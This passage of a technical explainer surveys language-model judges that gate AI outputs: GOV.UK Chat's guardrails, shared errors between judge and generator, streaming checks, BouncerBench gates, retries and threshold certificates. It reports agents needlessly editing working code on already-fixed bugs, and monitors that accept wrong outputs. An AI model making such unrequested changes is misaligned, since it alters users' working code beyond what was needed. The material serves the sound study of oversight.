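Many standards have no mechanical test, so developers ask a language model to apply them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, uses this kind of check. *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record by its developers, explains that testers had provoked problems the team didn't think better prompts could solve. The team considered three designs for the check.

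| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One model call per rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, more expensive and more likely to exceed usage limits |
| One call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt may fail |
| A model trained for the task | Accurate and tailored | Needs many examples, retraining and extra spending on each use |

The team chose to check all the rules in a single GPT-4o call, partly to meet a deadline. Its tests had shown good accuracy, though the record includes no error rates. The team planned to watch especially for false blocks because they would make the service less useful, and considered false passes acceptable in a closed pilot.

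*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation from April 2026, describes the same basic design. The judge returns "False | None" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" with the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The rule numbers recover some of the transparency that a separate call for each rule would have provided, but separate calls would still make it easier to adjust one rule without affecting how the model applies the others.

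GOV.UK Chat's rules cover matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric, so passing them is little evidence that an answer is correct. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90 percent accuracy in the team's latest assessment. The inaccurate answers often addressed only part of the question.

Judges that do check correctness make some typical errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models sometimes accept partial evidence for a whole requirement, which causes false passes, and sometimes add extra requirements, which causes false blocks. A judge can also quote a relevant condition and then ignore it. In an example from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), Sara earns $4 for each time she mows a lawn after the first four. The judge copied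 this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

### When the judge shares the generator's errors

A judge can be accurate overall and still catch few mistakes. Let W mean that the output is wrong and A that the judge accepts it. The chance that the system releases a wrong output is

P(W and A) = P(W) × P(A | W)

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring P(A | W), the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, because a judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept many of them. If 95 of 100 outputs are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 95 percent accurate but catches none of the five wrong outputs.

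A judge may accept a high share of wrong answers when it resembles the generator. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models check answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their own wrong answers. They also checked one another's mistakes. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges accepted each generator's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did little to help, because it repeated the same error or a compatible one 79.0 percent of the time.

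It is usually better to check an output with a different model than with the one that generated it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Results improved most when the judge came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers.

But models from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to checking a claim against a source. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

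n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included examples on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

A judge with a different design may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, language models gave the same verdict 96.0 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 50 percent.

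*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports more encouraging results. It compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges and found an average overlap of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Some overlap would occur by chance, since two judges that each erred independently on 20 percent of cases would share about 11 percent of their combined errors.

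Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found that models showed almost no leniency towards their own answers. The researchers altered facts in source passages, for example changing a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35 percent. GPT, Grok and Gemini models wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same models checked those answers against the original passages. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch a planted error in their own model's answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

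This experiment tests favouritism more than shared misunderstanding. The planted errors came from the altered passages rather than from the models' own misreadings, and the judges had correct passages that the generators never saw. Even so, the judges missed about 15 percent of the answers that simply repeated a planted error.

The contrast between these studies suggests that the evidence a judge reads matters at least as much as which company made the judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the generator didn't use. If the judge reads the same outdated staff record as the generator, it will probably approve the parental-leave answer from the previous section, but a current payroll record would expose the mistake.

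A more specific test can also help when no new evidence is available. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. The model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and the system kept the original answer only if the observation supported it. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that re-solved the problem independently.

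DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 record from the British government's technology department, lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the assistant's only large language model, so the same model wrote and checked the answers. The model may therefore repeat its own factual errors when it checks an answer. This matters much less for rules such as "no personal data", where the model can usually find the fault in the answer itself, than it would if the model had to decide whether the answer was true.

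### Confidence and consistency

A system without sources, tests or another model can still check an output using the generator's own behaviour. Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra compute. Asking the same question several times takes more, but can reveal fabricated answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that treats disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of fabrication.

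Checking whether repeated answers agree works well when errors are mostly random slips. In a test reported in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, three open models answered school mathematics problems four times each. All four answers agreed in 1,082 of 1,170 cases, and only one of those agreed answers was wrong. But agreement can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time, such as a date for Curie's nonexistent third prize.

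Mancoridis and Hitzig studied a related kind of consistency in ten leading models. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether its output had that property. Models whose judgments matched their outputs more often also repeated more medical mistakes that clinicians had identified. The pattern held across models but did not predict which topics a given model would get wrong. This is a reason not to choose a model for self-checking merely because it is consistent, although a sample of only ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

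### What happens after a rejection

The system can ask the model to try again, repair the output itself, pass it to a person or withhold it.

Retrying with feedback works best when the check identifies an exact fault, as ABDA-NL's quotation check does. It works badly with a lenient judge. Lu and colleagues show that if a system keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one, the share of correct answers approaches the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right), and more attempts cannot raise it above that. In the medical-image study, Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of checking and revision. Across the five sets of questions, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers ended up accepted but still wrong, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent were corrected.

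Repairing an output takes less work when the gate can locate the fault. Software from Umbraco, which makes tools for managing websites, can remove an email address that a pattern check has found. Its model judges can't locate a fault, so the software issues a warning instead. Conformal factuality repairs an output by deleting unsupported claims, but the gate should then check what remains.

Human review makes sense when the remaining question is what someone intended. When ABDA-NL's users describe a new rule in plain English, a language model translates it into formal notation. A program rejects malformed translations and allows three attempts in total. Another model then comments on the result, but only the user can approve it, after seeing the rule both as a sentence and in formal notation. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet transfer a conversation to an adviser, although the Government Digital Service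 plans to add this. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes live monitoring that flags possible problems for staff to review.

If no other option is suitable, the system can withhold the output and give a reason. GOV.UK Chat's developers considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but at first chose one general message.

### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Many assistants stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. Users therefore see part of an answer before any check that needs the whole answer can run. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and users liked streaming in tests. The Government Digital Service is considering streaming, but would first have to redesign some of the guardrails.

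One compromise is to check each sentence before displaying it. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for harmful content, compares the total delay under three designs. Let N be the number of tokens, v the number of tokens the model generates per second, M the number of sentences and D the time for one check.

- Checking the whole answer at the end takes N/v + D.
- Pausing the model to check each sentence takes N/v + MD.
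- Checking each sentence while the model writes the next takes N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D.

In *SentGuard*'s tests, the average answer had 160 tokens and 16 sentences or similar chunks, and a check took 0.036 seconds. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, an answer takes about 1.6 seconds with a single check at the end, 2.2 seconds if the model pauses for a check after each chunk, and 1.6 seconds if the checks run while the model keeps writing. With this last design, the first sentence appears after 0.14 seconds. But if a large model judge takes one second per check, the same design needs about 16 seconds, compared with 2.6 for a single check at the end.

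Checks on partial text are also less reliable, as *FreoStream* (2026) notes, because the gate runs before the rest of the answer is available. For example, an assistant might write, "You are eligible for parental leave. This assumes that you still work full-time." A gate that checks one sentence at a time may block the first sentence because the condition hasn't appeared yet. It may also release a correct opening that a later sentence contradicts.

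For simple patterns, a gate can avoid this problem by holding back a small piece of text. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a method that gives exactly the same result as a check on the full text, but only for a narrow set of rules stated in advance. Unlike a trained model, the method cannot recognise a paraphrase or use context. Umbraco's software runs pattern checks during streaming and model judges afterwards. By then, the user may already have read or acted on the answer, so a rejection can only retract or correct it. If the whole text is needed to judge whether an answer is supported, the answer should therefore stay hidden until the check is complete.

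## What do the two gates achieve together?

In BouncerBench, a preflight and a postflight gate together reduced the share of wrong outputs from 63.1 to 42.6 percent, but also blocked about a fifth of the correct ones. The postflight gate produced nearly all of the improvement. The value of a separate preflight gate depends on how many questions are ill-posed and on whether the system tries again after a rejection.

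### How BouncerBench works

Mathews and Nagappan built BouncerBench from SWE-bench, a collection of real Python repair tasks. Three software developers had rated each of 1,699 bug reports from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand). BouncerBench counts a report as vague if at least one developer rated it 2 or 3.

To test postflight gates, Mathews and Nagappan collected patches that AI systems had submitted to SWE-bench's leaderboards by April 2025. They kept 642 reports with fair tests and chose one patch for each. Of these patches, 405 are wrong because they fail at least one test, and 237 are correct. For the 103 vague reports, they chose only wrong patches, arguing that nobody can call an answer valuable when the question is vague.

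Each gate was a language model that picked one of four labels, and the two worst labels meant "block". Five models judged only the text. The sixth, Codex, a coding agent running o4-mini, could also read the project's files but not run them.

| System | Vague reports blocked | Clear reports blocked | Wrong patches blocked | Correct patches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
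| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.8% | 1.3% | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.9% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Codex | 21.5% | 4.0% | 61.0% | 16.9% |
| o4-mini | 26.8% | 5.4% | 46.2% | 13.1% |

The main metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passing and blocking. The best scores were 0.592 for reports (o4-mini) and 0.690 for patches (Codex). A gate that passes everything would score 0.38 on reports and 0.27 on patches, so Gemma 3, with 0.399 and 0.301, was barely better than no gate.

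A second metric, the I-Score, gives more weight to reports at the extremes:

I-Score = ⅔ × average of ±(rating − 1.5)

The sign is plus if the gate blocks the report and minus if the gate passes it. With these ratings, a gate that passes every report scores 0.19 and a perfect gate scores 0.53, although Mathews and Nagappan describe 0 as random performance and 1 as the best possible score. The best result, o4-mini's 0.271, is therefore about a quarter of the way from no gate to a perfect one.

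The corresponding O-Score weights each decision about a patch by the share of tests the patch passes. Blocking a patch that fails nearly every test adds almost nothing to the score, so it mainly reflects decisions about correct and nearly correct patches. Codex scored 0.320 and o4-mini 0.203, while the other four systems scored below zero.

These models date from spring 2025, and both the gates and the patches would probably be better today. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Mathews and Nagappan invite developers to submit newer systems to a leaderboard.

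BouncerBench's labels are also imperfect. OpenAI audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject working repairs. BouncerBench uses the same developers' ratings to decide which tests are fair, so some of its 405 "wrong" patches are probably correct.

### Following 642 reports through both gates

Mathews and Nagappan used o4-mini as the preflight gate and Codex as the postflight gate. The preflight gate stopped 20 of the 103 vague reports and 22 of the 539 clear ones, which left 600 patches. The postflight gate then blocked 229 wrong patches and 38 correct ones. Instead of 642 patches, a developer would receive 333, of which 142 would be wrong and 191 correct.

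Codex's error rates on all 642 patches make it possible to work out what each gate does alone.

| Gates in use | Wrong patches delivered | Correct patches delivered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 237 | 63.1% |
| Preflight only | 371 | 229 | 61.8% |
| Postflight only | 158 | 197 | 44.5% |
| Both | 142 | 191 | 42.6% |

Adding the preflight gate to the postflight gate removes another 16 wrong patches, but also another 6 correct ones. Even this small benefit comes partly from the test's design. Of the 34 wrong patches the preflight gate removed in total, 20 belonged to vague reports, for which Mathews and Nagappan had chosen only wrong patches.

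The combined gates also helped less on patches that came from a single repair system and weren't selected this way. The share of correct patches rose from 55.9 to 63.8 percent for SWE-agent, from 50.7 to 61.3 for Amazon Q and from 50.5 to 60.7 for OpenHands. The difference is only partly explained by better systems leaving less room for improvement, because the ratio of correct to wrong patches also rose less, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 for the three systems compared with 2.3 in the selected sample. OpenHands also lost 30.4 percent of its correct patches, probably because its patches were very long and the postflight gate often misjudged long patches.

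### Why reading the code helped only one gate

Codex did better than o4-mini alone on patches but slightly worse on reports. Its access to the code could hardly have helped with reports, because it consulted the project's files for only 40 of the 1,699 reports, compared with 252 of the 642 patches.

Codex and standalone o4-mini disagreed on 137 patches, and Codex was right about 94 of them. When Codex had read the code, it was right in 64 of 85 disagreements, compared with 30 of 52 when it hadn't. They also disagreed on 133 reports. Codex was right about only 57 of these, but it had read code for just 5 of the 133, so reading code can't explain most of its extra mistakes. One possible cause is that Codex ran o4-mini at low reasoning effort, while standalone o4-mini usually ran at medium.

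A patch names the files and functions it changes, so a gate can find the relevant code. A vague report often doesn't indicate where to look, and the missing information may be the reporter's intention, which the code doesn't contain. Reading code might still help a preflight gate, since Codex hardly tried it in this experiment. In the HiL-Bench experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 found far more gaps when it could inspect the database and documents.

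Some bug reports can only be judged by examining the code. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been correctly fixed. Like the question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, these reports have a false presupposition, because the bugs no longer exist. Five recent models still changed working code in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

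Instructing the models to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, raised correct abstention from 65.0 to 80.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5 to 88.5 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Asking them only to reproduce the bug didn't help. The fuller instruction also increased false blocks. When a weaker model had left a faulty repair in the code, the share of cases with wrongly no change rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent for Sonnet and from 77.3 to 93.6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

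### Does the preflight gate earn its place?

Mathews and Nagappan call the preflight gate's separate effect "very muted" and reasonably explain that most of the reports in this part of the test were clear. Only 16 percent of the 642 reports were vague, compared with 38 percent of the full 1,699. On the full set, o4-mini's rates correspond to about 174 vague reports and 57 clear ones blocked, so three in four blocked reports were vague, while fewer than half were in the smaller set.

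They also argue that a preflight gate is necessary because nobody can fairly evaluate an answer to a vague question. If a report could mean two things, a postflight gate may approve a patch that suits the wrong one, and testing would not reveal the mistake. But the postflight gate also receives the report, so a developer could instruct it to reject any patch for a vague report. They have therefore shown that the question must be checked, but not that this requires a separate gate.

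The best evidence for a separate gate comes from a Google study, *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), which tested both kinds of gate on 174 bugs that people had reported in the company's code. Before any repair, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each report and predicted whether the repair agent would succeed. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Pro described what a correct repair should do and judged the patch against that description. The preflight gate alone raised the success rate of repair attempts from 11 percent to 21 percent.

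| Patches the postflight gate accepts | Success rate, postflight only | Success rate, both gates | Bugs left with both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a positive verdict | 16% | 29% | 33 |
| Top quarter by confidence score | 21% | 35% | 25 |
| Top tenth by confidence score | 29% | 53% | 12 |

The preflight gate improved the success rate at every setting, even though the postflight gate also saw the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a patch readily accepts it, while a model that sees only the report judges the report's quality. If so, telling the postflight gate to check the question would work less well than a separate preflight check.

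The success rates leave out the repairs that the gates prevented. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that the preflight gate stopped about 30 of these. A fairer comparison would also make the postflight gate stricter until it alone let through as few patches as the two gates together.

Google's preflight gate also differs from BouncerBench's because it predicts whether one particular agent will succeed. It may therefore block a clear report of a difficult bug. Blocking such reports can be sensible if the goal is to save reviewers' time, but the gate would need new thresholds whenever the agent improved.

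A separate preflight gate is easiest to justify when false blocks do little harm. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of coding tasks, keeps a report only if three different models all rate it clear enough to act on. Losing some clear reports matters little because there are many others, whereas a customer whose clear request is blocked gets nothing. A preflight gate is also useful when the output can't reveal the fault. If an agent makes a needless change to code that already works, the tests may still pass, so a postflight gate that only runs tests could release the patch.

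### What retries do to an ill-posed question

The case for a preflight gate is stronger if the system tries again whenever the postflight gate rejects an answer. Suppose a question has no correct answer, the model never objects to it, and the postflight gate passes a share f of wrong outputs. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Codex, the best postflight gate in BouncerBench, blocked 61 percent of wrong patches, so f = 0.39. At that rate, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is 39 percent with one attempt, about 77 percent (1 − 0.61³) with three, and about 92 percent with five. A gate that blocks most wrong answers can therefore still release one for most ill-posed questions when the system gets several attempts.

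This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so a rejection doesn't change the next attempt's chances. In practice, a model often repeats its answer and the gate gives the same verdict. If the verdicts were always identical, the chance would stay at 39 percent however many times the system tried.

Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the gate passes 70 percent of wrong answers for half of the questions and 8 percent for the other half. The average pass rate is still 39 percent, but three attempts get a wrong answer through about 60 percent of the time. Such differences between questions always make the overall chance of a wrong answer getting through lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Feedback can raise that chance, because a model given the reason for a rejection may write a more convincing wrong answer.

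There is good evidence that such errors are correlated. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On difficult science questions, the same change reduced that share by about a quarter, so a developer has to test whether additional judge calls help.

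Retries are more useful for well-posed questions. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and τ the chance that the gate passes a correct output. The chance that the gate passes any given attempt is then

s = τp + f(1 − p)

and Iyengar's formula for the chance of delivering a correct answer within n attempts is

S = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With BouncerBench's figures (p = 0.37, τ = 0.83 and f = 0.39), a single attempt delivers a correct patch about 31 percent of the time and a wrong one 25 percent of the time. Three independent attempts raise these rates to 51 and 41 percent. The first factor, τp/s, is the gate's precision, which is 55 percent here, and retries cannot raise it. For an ill-posed question p is zero, so the precision is zero and retries can only add wrong answers.

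The value of retrying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted up to 8 for a wrong one that passed the tests, and gave 0 if no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. If a question has no correct answer, the best number is always zero, and only a check on the question can detect this before the first attempt.

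A weak preflight gate doesn't make up for unlimited retries. If o4-mini stops 26.8 percent of ill-posed questions and the rest get three independent attempts, about 57 percent of all ill-posed questions still receive a wrong answer. With only one attempt and no preflight gate, the figure would be 39 percent. But a system with no second attempt loses every correct answer that the postflight gate blocks. In one of Iyengar's tests on SWE-bench Verified, filtering single attempts lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

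### Checking facts before answering and contradictions afterwards

Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method from Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, builds both gates from prompts to a single model. The basic version, called Grounded, works in three steps:

1. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. For each piece, it states the fact it would rely on and its confidence from 0 to 100.
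3. If the average confidence is at least 90, the model answers using the accepted facts. Otherwise, the system replies "I don't know".

The Adaptive version also marks each fact as critical or supporting. It requires the critical facts to have an average confidence of at least 65, with each at 40 or more. Only this version has a postflight gate. After the model answers, the system prompts it to check whether the answer contradicts any accepted fact, and abstains if it does.

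Şenol tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and five models on 300 questions from Natural Questions. The baseline prompt told the models to reason first and always give an answer.

| Method | TruthfulQA: wrong answers | TruthfulQA: correct answers | Natural Questions: wrong answers | Natural Questions: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
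| Always answer | 13.1% | 86.9% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Grounded | 8.9% | 78.6% | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| Adaptive | 8.9% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 56.7% |

The two-gate version, Adaptive, did no better overall than the one-gate version. It also changes the preflight gate's rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contradiction check. That check probably adds little, because the model has just written its answer from the accepted facts and the answer will seldom contradict them. If the model assigns high confidence to the false claim that Curie won a third prize in 1921, the answer "1921" agrees with that claim and passes both gates. BouncerBench's postflight gate had more evidence to use because Codex could compare the patch with the project's actual code.

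The benefit of the preflight gate depends heavily on the questions. On TruthfulQA, Grounded lost about two correct answers for every wrong one it avoided, a tradeoff worthwhile only if a wrong answer does roughly twice as much harm as a correct one does good. On Natural Questions, where the models made many more mistakes, Grounded avoided about four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. Both tests use questions that have answers, so they measure whether the method detects missing knowledge, not ill-posed questions.

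### Computing cost and delay

A preflight gate runs on every question but saves the work on those it blocks. Let c₁ be the cost of the preflight gate, g the cost of generating an answer, c₂ the cost of the postflight gate, and b the share of questions that the preflight gate blocks. With one attempt per question, the average cost is

C = c₁ + (1 − b)(g + c₂)

The preflight gate therefore saves computing when c₁ is less than b(g + c₂). In BouncerBench's run of 642 reports, b was 6.5 percent, so the gate would have to use less than about a fifteenth of the computing needed to write and check a patch. This is realistic for a coding agent that works for many minutes, but not for a short chatbot answer. A full BouncerBench run with Codex cost $27.35 for 2,341 decisions, or a little over one cent each.

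Google's preflight gate blocked nearly four-fifths of the bugs with one call to a small model per report. Each call could save up to 20 repair attempts of up to 25 steps each. The saving is large, but some of the skipped attempts would have fixed the blocked bugs.

Retries increase the work saved each time the preflight gate stops an ill-posed question. With f = 0.39 and a limit of three independent attempts, the system would otherwise generate and check about two answers to such a question, on average, before delivering one or giving up. Stopping at the first accepted answer also saves work on sound questions. In Iyengar's simulations of programming tasks, this used 5 to 25 percent less computing than always generating the planned number of answers, with about the same success rate.

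Chain-of-Self-Questioning has three or four stages but makes more calls than that, because it asks about each fact separately. A question that requires four facts takes six calls in the Grounded version and seven in the Adaptive version, which adds a contradiction check. The system can ask about all four facts at the same time, so the user waits for only three or four rounds of calls.

A developer can hide the delay from a preflight gate by starting the answer while the gate is running and discarding the draft if the gate blocks the question. This saves less computation than waiting for the gate. It is also unsafe if an agent can send messages or edit files, so such an agent should wait for the gate's decision before acting.

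## How are thresholds set, and what error rate can be guaranteed?

A stricter threshold stops more bad questions and outputs but also blocks more good ones, so a developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up for each error avoided. With enough labelled examples, the developer can also set a limit on an error rate and show that the gate probably meets it. That guarantee holds only while the questions and the system stay similar to those tested.

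### Coverage against error

Şenol ran the Grounded version of Chain-of-Self-Questioning on TruthfulQA with several thresholds for the models' average stated confidence.

| Confidence required | Questions answered | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.5% | 10.9% |
| 70 | 94.3% | 10.8% |
| 80 | 93.7% | 10.5% |
| 90 | 87.6% | 8.9% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 changed almost nothing, because few scores lay in that range. A developer therefore has to see how the scores are distributed on real questions before choosing a threshold.

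The phrase "error rate" can also refer to several quantities. Suppose a model would answer 200 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and the gate releases 50 of those wrong answers along with 50 correct ones. The system then answers 5 percent of all questions wrongly and releases 25 percent of the model's wrong answers, and 50 percent of the answers it releases are wrong.

### Setting the threshold from costs

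Let q be the probability that a question is ill-posed, given its score. Let L be the cost of a false pass and B the cost of a false block. Passing the question costs qL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)B, so the gate should block when

qL > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q > B / (B + L)

If a false pass has a loss of 9 and a false block has a loss of 1, the threshold for q, the probability that the question is ill-posed, is 0.1. At q = 0.2, the expected loss is 1.8 for passing and 0.8 for blocking, so the gate should block the question. At q = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.45 for passing and 0.95 for blocking, so the gate should pass it. The same rule works for a postflight gate if q is the probability that the output is inadmissible.

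This is Chow's rule in another form. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* follows it too.

The two gates usually need different thresholds because their mistakes do different amounts of harm. If the postflight gate catches two-thirds of the bad answers to ill-posed questions, the expected loss from a false pass at the preflight gate falls from 9 to about 3, ignoring computation. This raises the preflight threshold from 0.1 to 0.25, so the gate rejects fewer doubtful questions.

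The rule needs a probability, but most scores only rank cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used 500 labelled trivia questions to convert Qwen3-14B's assessment of its own answers into a probability. They also trained a separate version of the model to judge the answers. At the same required confidence levels, this judge raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut errors among the answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. A better score can improve both figures, whereas moving a threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. On real search questions, the judge still did better than the model's own assessment, but worse than a system that never answers.

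Stating the threshold in the prompt does not replace applying it outside the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models and found that offering the option to abstain greatly increased abstention, while changing the required confidence had little effect. When the required confidence was 75 percent, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

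### Why one confidence threshold cannot serve both gates

Wagner divided SelfAware questions into three classes: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the mean.

| Score | Correct | Wrong but answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
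| Answerability | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Answer confidence separates correct answers from everything else, but it barely distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold high enough to stop nearly all unanswerable questions will also stop many correct answers. The answerability score, which comes from a probe on the hidden states, separates unanswerable questions from the other two classes. But wrong and correct answers get almost the same score, so no threshold on it can remove many wrong answers without also removing correct ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

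Wagner retrained the probe without any wrong answers, because the original training data had labeled both correct and wrong answers "answerable," which might have explained this. Wrong answers still scored much closer to correct ones than to unanswerable questions.

This doesn't mean that hidden states contain no information about correctness. A different probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.88. The difficulty comes from using one of these two scores for both jobs. Wagner's policy uses both, and releases an answer only if

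answerability ≥ τ_A and answer confidence ≥ τ_C

The first condition can serve as the preflight gate and the second as the postflight gate.

### What a certificate guarantees

Wagner set two limits for this policy. The system could answer at most 15 percent of the unanswerable questions and release at most 50 percent of the wrong answers to answerable ones. Both limits had to hold simultaneously with 90 percent confidence. Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data, fixed them, counted errors on a second part, and used a third to measure how many correct answers the policy kept.

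In the simplest case, the gate stops every unanswerable question in a random sample. If its true pass rate for such questions were 15 percent, the chance of stopping all n of them would be 0.85ⁿ, which is 10.3 percent for n = 14 and 8.7 percent for n = 15. Stopping all of 15 unanswerable questions is therefore enough to support a 15 percent upper limit on the pass rate with 90 percent confidence.

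Wagner needed two limits to hold at once, so the test required 95 percent confidence for each. With a 5 percent chance of a mistake on each limit, the chance of a mistake on at least one is at most 10 percent. To pass at this stricter level, a gate must be tested on 19 unanswerable questions with none answered.

If k of n bad cases get through, the upper bound is the rate r at which so few would occur only 5 percent of the time:

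P(k or fewer passes in n, given rate r) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold policy answered none of 41 unanswerable questions, which gives a bound of 7 percent, and released 3 of 18 wrong answers, which gives a bound of 38 percent. Both bounds are within the limits. On Qwen2.5-3B, the policy answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, which raised the bound to 16 percent, and the policy failed.

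| Policy | Correct answers kept, Llama-3.1-8B | Models on which it met both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on answer confidence | 31% (5 of 16) | 3 of 5 |
| Threshold on answerability | 44% (7 of 16) | 3 of 5 |
| Two thresholds | 75% (12 of 16) | 2 of 5 |
| Learned fusion of both scores | 81% (13 of 16) | 2 of 5 |

The fusion combines the two scores into one number, so a single threshold can work if that number contains both kinds of information. The fusion beats two thresholds by one answer, which is too little to show which is better. The published results include separate bounds for the fusion on the two kinds of error, although Wagner argues that it can't provide separate guarantees for them. The fusion does lose the explanation for each block. With two thresholds, the system can tell the user whether the question or the answer caused the problem.

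The 75 percent is probably also optimistic. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 random divisions of the same data, the policy met both limits in 68 of them and kept 59 percent of the correct answers on average. On the three smaller models, the policy met both limits in only 18 to 32 of 100 divisions.

Even a policy that meets these limits can release many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 42 percent of the answerable questions correctly. If the gate releases 75 percent of the correct answers and 3 of every 18 wrong ones, nearly a quarter of the released answers will be wrong. Tighter limits would require more data, since each test had only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

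The results on CREPE's Reddit questions were much weaker. Wagner used only the answerability score there, with a limit of 15 percent on questions with false presuppositions and 95 percent confidence. Four of the five models met the limit, but the gates kept only 9 to 25 percent of the sound questions. At its test rates, the gate for Llama-3.1-8B, which kept 25 percent, would stop about 231 of 250 flawed questions but also about 560 of 750 sound ones, a loss few services could accept.

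### When flawed questions are rare

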